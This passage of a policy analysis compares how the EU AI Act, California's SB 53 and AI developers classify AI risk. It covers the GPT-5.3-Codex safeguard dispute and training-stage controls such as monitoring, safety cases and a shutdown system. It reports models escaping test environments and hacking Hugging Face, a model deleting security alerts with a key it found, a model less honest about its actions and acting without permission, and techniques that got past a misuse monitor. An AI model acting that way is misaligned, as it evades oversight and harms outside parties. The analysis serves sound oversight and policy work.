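The company must then write its assessment before putting the product on the market. According to the Commission's draft, the assessment should describe the intended purpose, explain why the use is on the list, state which condition applies and why, and explain why the software does not perform profiling. The company must also register the product.

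In the second version, the software scores each applicant from 0 to 100 for how well they match the job. The score evaluates the person, so it counts as profiling, and it also influences who gets an interview. The product is now high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application and can ignore the scores. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about a tool whose rankings users can override, because the rankings are still a primary input to the decision.

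A third version, which lists the applicants who match a recruiter's search for "at least five years' experience", is harder to classify. The Commission exempts a searchable CV database but treats a tool as high-risk if it searches a recruitment agency's CVs by criteria such as years of experience and produces a shortlist. The difference may be that the second tool selects the candidates itself. But a recruiter who searches the database and invites only the people it returns has also used it to make a shortlist.

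The third version also shows that a test based on function can miss harmful errors. Suppose 400 people apply and the software misreads the dates of previous jobs on 20 of their CVs, making those applicants look less experienced than they are. They could disappear from the search results even though the software never evaluated them. If the company had to classify the tool by its unmitigated consequence, as a British nuclear site would, it would have to consider that the missing applicants might go unnoticed.

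Small differences in design can change a system's risk classification. In the Commission's view, software that writes a job description from qualifications chosen by a recruiter is exempt. If the software chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because those qualifications help determine who can get the job.

The company cannot avoid this by selling the database and the scoring software as separate modules. If their combined output materially influences decisions about individuals, the Commission treats them as one high-risk system, even if one module would be exempt on its own. The same applies to AI agents that work together towards a listed use. ONR has a similar rule for nuclear modifications.

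The European Commission writes in the draft's general principles that a company marketing a general-purpose assistant for every kind of office work, including hiring, cannot make it low-risk by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. The exclusion has to be clear and consistent across the instructions, contracts and advertising. An employer that changes an exempt product's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, for example by adapting the CV database to rank applicants, can become responsible for the provider's duties.

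A provider can also conclude that its product falls outside the list of high-risk uses. Article 6(4) applies only to systems with a listed use, so this provider does not have to write an assessment or register an exemption. The Commission places software that looks for discriminatory wording in job advertisements outside the list, but treats software that schedules interviews as listed and exempt. Neither product chooses candidates, yet only the scheduling software would appear in the database. A provider that wants to avoid attention therefore has a reason to argue that its product is outside the list, and nobody could tell from the database that it had done so.

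### What the register no longer shows

In 2025, the Commission proposed to stop requiring providers to register exempted systems. An authority could then have asked for a provider's assessment only if it had heard about the system another way. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversee the application of EU privacy law, objected in a joint opinion delivered on 20 January 2026.

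Lawmakers reached a compromise on 7 May, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's update *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Parliament voted for it on 16 June, and the final regulation came into force on 27 July. The regulation kept the registration requirement but deleted points 7 and 9 from Section B of Annex VIII, which lists the information a provider must submit about an exempted system.

Point 7 had required a short summary of the provider's grounds for the exemption, and point 9 had required a list of the EU countries where the system was available. Both points appear in the copy of the original Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A public summary of the provider's reasons is no longer required. The table compares the old and new entries with the entry for a high-risk system, using the current text in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*.

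| Information in the entry | Exempted system, original Act | Exempted system, since July 2026 | High-risk system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, product name and status | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Condition that the provider relies on | Yes | Yes | Does not apply |
| Summary of the grounds for exemption | Yes | No | Does not apply |
| EU countries where it is available | Yes | No | Yes |
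| Data used and how the system works | No | No | Yes, in brief |
| Instructions for use | No | No | Yes, with exceptions for some sensitive uses |

The legislators' stated reason was to reduce compliance costs. The regulation's preamble describes registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but says the requirements should be more proportionate because these systems do not pose a significant risk. It adds that providers must still document their assessments and that national authorities should be able to request them.

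The point about low risk assumes that the provider classified the system correctly, which a reader of the register might want to check. The saving is also small, because a provider still has to write down why a condition applies, and point 7 required little more than a shortened version of that document. Providers may save some legal review, since companies take more care over statements that rivals and journalists can read, but that care was part of the benefit of the requirement.

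In the recruitment example, a reader of the register could still learn that the product "organises job applications" and that the company relies on the condition for narrow procedural tasks. Without the company's reasons, the reader could not tell whether it had considered the search function. A job applicant who suspected that the software had filtered them out would have little to put in a complaint. A Portuguese official reading the entry could not tell whether anyone sold the product in Portugal.

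EDF had to send the French regulator its reasons for treating fuel changes as minor, whereas an AI provider now has to give its reasons only if an authority asks. But regulators don't always check the summaries they receive. The NRC, for example, stopped reviewing the ones it gets from American reactor operators. The summaries the EU had planned to require from AI providers would have been public, so an outsider could have found a weak argument even if no official had looked.

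### When an authority disagrees

If an enforcement authority has sufficient reason to think that an exempted system is high-risk, it must evaluate the provider's classification under Article 80 of the Act. If it finds that the provider was wrong, it must order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules and can set a deadline. The provider must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU, and the authority can restrict or withdraw the system if the provider does not act.

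The provider faces a fine if it fails to comply by the deadline or if it misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk requirements. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time does not face a fine under Article 80. This is reasonable for a company that misunderstood a new and complicated law, but it also weakens the deterrent against misclassification.

For instance, suppose complying with the high-risk rules costs a provider €100,000 a year, and an authority finds after three years that the provider wrongly exempted its product. The provider has saved €300,000. Unless the authority can show that the mistake was deliberate, the provider keeps that money and starts complying. Correcting a finished product may cost more than designing it properly, but if the extra cost is €50,000, the provider is still €250,000 better off than a competitor that classified the same product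 correctly from the start.

The written assessment could help an authority tell a mistake from an evasion. An assessment that discusses the search function but reaches the wrong conclusion suggests an honest mistake, while leaving the function out is harder to defend. But a careful lawyer can write a plausible assessment for a weak exemption, so the authority would also need to compare it with the product and its advertising.

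An authority can request a file without showing that it suspects an error, so it could check a random sample of exemptions. That would be the most useful response to the loss of the public summaries. However, the Act sets no minimum number of checks. An authority that waits for complaints will hear mainly about systems whose effects people notice, and few applicants know which software rejected them.

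The 2026 regulation also gave the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole responsibility for supervising most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office would supervise a recruitment tool that a large AI developer built on its own model, while a national authority would supervise a similar tool that a start-up built on another company's model. A national authority that suspects a breach by the large developer can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office must reply within four months.

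The AI Office can inspect a company's offices, order access to a system and demand an explanation of how it works. If the company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose a penalty of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. It can also fine a company for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, which would include failing to register an exemption.

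The Commission may add a condition for exemption if there is concrete and reliable evidence that harmless systems are being classed as high-risk, and must delete a condition that proves too generous. Patterns in providers' reasons for claiming exemption would have been useful evidence for either decision, but the Commission will now need authorities to collect those reasons by requesting files.

### No cases before December 2027

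The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. Legislators blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The power to reclassify systems has applied since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*. But the rules for classifying them do not apply yet, so there are no enforcement decisions to show whether providers exempt too many systems.

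Evidence may also accumulate slowly after that date, because the high-risk rules will not apply to a system already on the market unless its design changes significantly. Companies can keep selling new copies of the same model. A recruitment company that launches its scoring software in November 2027 could therefore avoid the high-risk duties for years without claiming an exemption. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

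The European Commission was supposed to publish its guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026 but did not release a draft until 19 May. Companies and others could comment until 23 July. In September, the guidelines were still a draft awaiting formal adoption, according to the Commission's help page for companies, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

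Under the draft's general principles, providers in doubt may put questions to the Commission's AI Act service desk or to the authorities. The EU's rule for genetically modified microbes is firmer, since doubt about the class normally means stricter protective measures. The narrow reading of the four conditions also favours stricter treatment of AI products. But an unsure provider can still decide in its own favour, register the product and start selling it without waiting for an answer.

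### Models above the compute threshold

The Act has a separate procedure for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The most powerful are classed as having *systemic risk*, which the European Commission describes as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. Developers of these models have extra duties, which they can meet by following an EU code of practice.

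A model is presumed to belong to this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this threshold, or of learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, from the Act's preamble, explains that training takes considerable planning and that companies allocate computing power in advance. A developer can therefore often give notice before it has finished the model.

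With its notification, the developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A hypothetical example is a model trained on weather records with a huge amount of computing power, although the developer would first have to explain why such a specialised model counted as general-purpose. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission decides whether to accept the argument, and if it does not, the model stays in the higher class.

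This procedure is much less deferential than the one for recruitment tools, where the provider's decision stands unless an authority overturns it. The threshold is also easier to check, since a developer's computing records can show whether a model passed it, while "narrow procedural task" needs interpretation. However, the amount of computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so the Commission can also designate a model that it considers to pose systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

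It is unclear whether any developer has tried to rebut the presumption. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 52 does not require it to publish developers' arguments or its replies. If a developer's argument failed, its model would appear on the list like any other. If the argument succeeded, outsiders might notice only that a model they believed had passed the threshold was missing from the list.

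## OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.3-Codex under California law

European legislators set the computing threshold for powerful AI models themselves. California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, instead lets each large AI developer write its own risk scale and requires the developer to follow it. A dispute over the law began a month later, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity but did not apply a safeguard that its own rules appeared to require for such models.

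### What SB 53 requires

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it will prevent catastrophic risks. The developer must not make misleading statements about its compliance. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The developer can change its framework, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

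The law also requires the framework to explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from its staff's use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must send a summary of any assessment of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The state receives the developer's conclusions, but not necessarily the test results behind them. It does not approve models before staff use them or the developer releases them.

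Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Suppose adding a missing safeguard would delay a model by two weeks and cost the developer $20 million in sales. Even if the developer were certain to be caught without it, a single maximum penalty would be only a twentieth of that. A court could find several violations, and a lawsuit would also hurt the company's reputation, but the fine alone is a weak deterrent. Gallagher makes a similar point in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, comparing the maximum with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

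### OpenAI's own scale

The rules in dispute came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three kinds of risk and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. Its required safeguards include one against *misalignment*, here meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research.

| Risk | A model is High if it can | What High requires | A model is Critical if it can |
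|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Help a novice create a known threat | Stronger security, and safeguards against misuse before public release | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale staff use | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
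| AI self-improvement | Help each OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would | Stronger security | Fully automate AI research |

If a model reaches Critical in any category, OpenAI must halt its development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's staff test a model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI's leadership appoints the panel's members and can decide without consulting the panel. EDF's internal panels also advised managers, but EDF had to tell the French regulator which operations it planned to authorise.

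The High and Critical ratings do not take safeguards into account. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, to estimate what a determined attacker could get from it. This resembles the British nuclear rule on unmitigated consequence. OpenAI considers safeguards only later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model. OpenAI makes that decision itself even when the rating is High, whereas the file for a British nuclear site normally goes to ONR if it has a top rating.

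### A precautionary rating

OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and multi-step attacks against simulated networks. It was the first OpenAI model to pass the company's thresholds on all three. It completed 80 percent of the network scenarios, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

OpenAI considered these passes necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so it could have asked for more evidence before raising the model's class. Instead, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model on 5 February, said the company had no definitive evidence that the model was High but would treat it as High because it could not rule this out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote less cautiously that the model "hits" High (Fortune, 2026).

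The rating led OpenAI to use several layers of protection against misuse. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored what users asked and what the model answered, and restricted suspicious accounts. Frequent users of the riskiest functions had to verify their identity.

On a deliberately difficult test set, the monitor caught 77.8 percent of the risky requests and 88.8 percent of the risky answers. If its misses were independent, both checks would fail about 2.5 percent of the time (0.222 × 0.112). But a user who disguises an attack as routine security work may get past both checks at once, a common-cause failure. Testers also found six techniques that got past the monitor on every request in a sample set. OpenAI decided not to delay the release over these, partly because it had other safeguards.

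### Two readings of one row

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had left out safeguards that its framework requires. For models with High cybersecurity capability, the framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" during "large-scale internal deployment", which means extensive use by staff.

OpenAI pointed to the description of the risk in the same row. A model that could hack past OpenAI's monitoring and its *sandboxes*, the isolated environments where models run, could undermine the company's control of every other risk, which would be a common-cause failure. The framework describes this danger as arising "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both capabilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex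 had not shown long-range autonomy.

OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that the wording was ambiguous and said it had realised this only recently. But the previous November, it had predicted that its models would reach High "in the near future", so it had time to clarify the rule before the ambiguity mattered.

OpenAI's reading makes sense given the rule's purpose. If a model cannot act alone for long, it is less likely to escape its sandbox and sabotage research, and safeguards against that would achieve little.

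The text supports the Midas Project's reading, though. The requirement's stated condition is large-scale use by staff, and it does not mention autonomy. An appendix to the framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one argument OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with the risk of misalignment. That argument would have almost no use if the requirement applied only to models with long-range autonomy. The appendix is only illustrative, so this evidence is not conclusive.

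Other readers understood the rule the same way. A commentary on the new framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered this kind of safeguard. After the release, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

The two readings differ in practice when a model's autonomy is uncertain. Under OpenAI's reading, the company needs no safeguards against misalignment until a model shows long-range autonomy, while the Midas Project's reading requires them unless OpenAI can show that the model lacks autonomy or is safe for another reason.

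### The evidence on autonomy

An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. One of the proxies was TerminalBench, which tests how well AI agents carry out command-line tasks. In the system card, OpenAI admitted that it had neither robust tests of long-range autonomy nor a firm threshold for it, so the proxy results are weak evidence that the model lacks this ability.

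Some of the other results in the system card support OpenAI's position. Irregular, an outside security company, tested the model on multi-stage attacks that required planning and recovery from setbacks, and the model completed none of them.

However, OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and then completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the flaw in the test that had allowed this, the model kept trying similar methods without success. A US government testing centre also saw the model make progress on difficult security problems over tens of hours of analysis.

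METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task would take a person if a model can complete it half the time. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* gives METR's estimates as about 2 hours 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which OpenAI's competitor Anthropic released in the same month as GPT-5.3-Codex. These figures are for other models, but they suggest that models could soon work alone for much longer, so a claim that a model lacks autonomy could quickly become out of date.

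OpenAI also had some evidence that the model was unlikely to misbehave. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found low rates of deception, although the model was better than earlier ones at sabotaging AI research when told to. OpenAI's monitoring of staff use also suggested a low tendency towards misalignment. But OpenAI only reviewed actions afterwards, and it conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for staff use. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI probably had not met its own requirement.

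OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High cybersecurity capability, so it assumed that the model did. It also had no reliable way to measure long-range autonomy, but assumed that the model lacked it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, the safeguards would have applied even on its own reading.

In July 2026, two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released, escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). Although the attack does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February, it shows that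 within six months OpenAI's models combined hacking ability with long-range autonomy, which OpenAI had treated as a future problem.

### What the Attorney General did

In February, the office of California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating OpenAI. It was also building its own AI expertise, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex has followed, so no court has decided which reading is correct.

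Bonta did act on the Hugging Face attack, announcing an investigation in August and serving a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and breaking its own internal policies.

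Those accusations resemble what SB 53 prohibits, but the lawsuit's two claims rest on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. He also wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

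The case also shows how hard it can be for the state to check a developer's account. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with his office, published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

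### The operator in every role

Southern California Edison classified its new steam generators by answering questions that the NRC had written, and Boeing chose from classes in federal guidance. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote the scale itself, measured the model, interpreted the unclear rule and judged whether it had complied. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle the dispute before the model's release.

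A developer in this position has a reason to rate its models as less capable than they are. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety framework, as saying that an earlier version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had given in to this pressure.

GPT-5.3-Codex is also evidence that a developer can resist this pressure. OpenAI chose the higher cybersecurity class without proof that the model belonged there, and accepted the extra monitoring and identity checks that came with it. But OpenAI already had the safeguards against misuse that this rating required. It was less cautious about autonomy, which would have required safeguards for staff use that it was still developing. A regulator should therefore look at the decisions that determine which safeguards apply, as well as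 at the rating itself.

Disclosure also worked, because OpenAI had published both its framework and its interpretation of the rule, and the Midas Project could compare them within days of the release. Boeing's regulator, by contrast, could not learn from the certification documents how MCAS worked. Outsiders still could not check OpenAI's judgement of the model's autonomy, because it depended partly on internal experts. The model was also already in use by the time outsiders objected.

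Gallagher reports that Dean Ball sees SB 53's lack of detailed standards as a strength, because AI changes too quickly for policymakers to choose the right ones. This is a good reason to let developers propose the technical tests, but a weaker reason to let them settle disputes about what their own rules mean, since a regulator could settle those disputes without writing the rules.

### A new framework with fewer commitments

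OpenAI promised in February to clarify the wording in future versions of the *Preparedness Framework*. By August, it had paused its largest planned training run and was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

By then OpenAI had named a new document as its framework for SB 53, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. OpenAI still uses the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach, including where that goes beyond legal requirements. Anthropic had already separated its legal framework from its more detailed voluntary policy.

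The new document covers a broader range of harms than the *Preparedness Framework*. It uses the law's definition of catastrophic harm, which starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the framework covers only harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The new document also covers attempts to manipulate the public and the loss of human control over a model.

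However, OpenAI's legal framework is much less specific about safeguards. Its second cybersecurity tier describes almost the same abilities as the old High threshold, but lists no safeguards that a model in that tier must have. OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures that reduce risks to acceptable levels, and decides for itself what is acceptable. The Midas Project was able to challenge the release of GPT-5.3-Codex because a table listed a safeguard that seemed to be missing. If OpenAI gave its staff a similar model today, an outsider could not tell from the legal framework's tiers which safeguards to look for.

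## Training, testing and staff use of AI models

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a model that OpenAI had already released. Developers also decide how risky their work is before release, when a model should have little or no contact with the outside world. In 2026 OpenAI twice paused such work after models in testing and training got out of their closed environments.

### Five stages

A model usually goes through five overlapping stages. For example, developers test it throughout training, and staff may use an early version while training continues.

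| Stage | What the developer does | What could go wrong | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | Trains the model on huge amounts of text and other data | Someone steals the model, or it becomes more capable than expected | EU notification above the computing threshold |
| Reinforcement learning | Sets the model tasks, often with tools, and rewards good results | The model learns to cheat or acts outside its closed environment | EU code: light tests at points the developer chooses |
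| Capability testing | Measures what the model can do, sometimes without its usual refusals | A simulated attack reaches a real company, or the tests understate the model's ability | The same |
| Staff use | Lets employees use the model on the company's code and messages | The model leaks data, sabotages research or runs without anyone's knowledge | California: regular summaries of the developer's risk assessments |
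| Release | Gives customers access | Criminals misuse the model, or its mistakes affect many people | EU: full assessment and report; United States: voluntary early access |

Developers used to treat release as the stage that mattered most. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), only models rated Critical needed safeguards during development as well as before deployment. Waiting until deployment to require safeguards makes sense for misuse, because criminals need access to a model to use it, but less sense for a model that can act by itself. If such a model is trained with tools, it could cause harm outside the company as soon as its containment fails.

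Staff use carries a similar risk. METR examined AI agents that staff were using at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. METR did not report that such a deployment had happened.

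### Where the law begins

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to meet their duties for models with systemic risk. A developer that signs the code writes its own safety framework and runs light tests during development, for example after a set amount of computing. The developer must complete a full risk assessment before it puts the model on the EU market. It also reports to the Commission's AI Office but does not have to wait for approval.

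Signatories also promise to continue developing a model only if they find its risks acceptable. The code therefore applies to training and testing, but the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable.

A model gets lighter treatment if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model, such as one that has already had a full assessment. Suppose a developer has assessed one model for the risk of cyberattacks and then trains a cheaper version. It qualifies if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause an attack, it scores no higher on quick tests, and the developer knows of no other difference that would increase the risk. The developer then does not need independent evaluators to test it for that risk. American reactor operators make a similar comparison when they check a modification against the existing safety report.

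GPT-6.1 Astra shows how such a comparison could go wrong. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest with users about its actions than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and would push ahead with a task without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release. A quick test of hacking ability might have shown no difference between the two models. The code requires developers to consider known differences in how models tend to behave, but developers will know of them only if they test for them, as OpenAI did.

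The AI Act's duties apply to models that companies put on the EU market, so a model that a developer keeps for its own research can fall outside them. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a model called Model 2 that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A regulator that examines models only after release would never examine such a model.

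California's SB 53 covers staff use of AI models, but the companies' legal frameworks barely address it. OpenAI applies its framework to staff use only "in some cases", and only to the risk that a model gets around oversight. Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised Anthropic's framework for having no binding provisions on staff use. According to Zvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the document as necessary for flexibility.

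In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the federal government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), describes the result as licensing in practice.

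Even a strict version of this arrangement would start late. Amodei wrote that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, although selected partners had access earlier. A review beginning 30 days before general release would have started in May, about three months after Anthropic first had the models.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company had focused its monitoring on staff use and on reinforcement learning for its most advanced models, because it considered these the highest-risk work. It had not monitored all the other runs in which models used tools. OpenAI had in effect classified its own work by risk and monitored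 less of the work it thought safer.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity from July through its expanded monitoring system. It sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That suggests better monitoring could have prevented the break-in, though OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the replay, and somebody would still have had to act on the alert.

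In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It expected staff to pause the work if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

In a second incident, on 20 September, a model in training found a gap in the restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot. In its safety case for this work, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

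The first assumption was wrong, but the second held. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The August procedure had given them 30 minutes.

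OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that training resumed on 1 October without internet access. OpenAI also abandoned training the model involved, even though the reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour.

The safety case did not prevent the escape, but it stated OpenAI's assumptions clearly enough to show which one had failed. Edison's file on the San Onofre generators was much less useful for this, because most of its answers were "N/A".

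### The rules that followed

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides the work into three stages, which are research, staff use and release. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, so each move is a hold point. During research, OpenAI is less sure how a model will behave, so it relies mainly on closed environments and monitoring. Once staff use begins, the model may have access to the internet, internal messages and company code, so its good behaviour and controls on the wider system matter more.

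Another new system, called Control Room, can stop a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction. Every research job that uses an AI agent needs an approved safety case, and the computers that run the model check with Control Room before they generate output. If Control Room fails, those computers refuse all requests, according to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*. The job no longer has to carry out its own shutdown, which corrects a weakness from September, but someone still has to decide to send the instruction.

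Like the rules at a British nuclear site, these include hold points, safety cases and internal reviewers, but no regulator has approved the arrangements or has to agree to the most hazardous work. OpenAI wrote only that its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee "may" review and oversee the decisions.

In guidelines for reinforcement learning published on 29 September, OpenAI also called safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected complexity. An outsider should therefore not treat an approved AI safety case as equivalent to the one for the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

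### A low rating for models of limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models up to 15 July. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. It argues partly that severe misalignment is unlikely, that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. But it claims only that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in most situations without Anthropic knowing.

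In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that Anthropic's low risk rating was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and to Anthropic's training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

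METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Anthropic's rating depends mainly on what the models cannot do, so each more capable model could make it wrong. A rating that depended mainly on proven safeguards might have survived some improvement in the models. Similarly, an acid tank can correctly be rated low-risk because it is nearly empty, but that gives no reason to trust the valve or the wall, and the tank needs a new rating when someone fills it.

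METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on a combined benchmark score 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If a year of progress used to make a classification out of date, the same progress would now take a little over six months (12 / 1.9), or about four months at the top of the range. Anthropic finished training two newer internal models, Model 3 and Model 4, between August and October, after the period its report covered.

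METR found a similar problem in another part of Anthropic's report, on the risk that AI speeds up research faster than people can control it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a very low rating.

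A low rating based on limited ability therefore needs an expiry condition. OpenAI's legal framework similarly requires a written justification that includes the foreseeable conditions under which it may no longer hold. If a model is rated low-risk because it cannot complete a long cyberattack, the rating could expire the first time the model completes one in a test.

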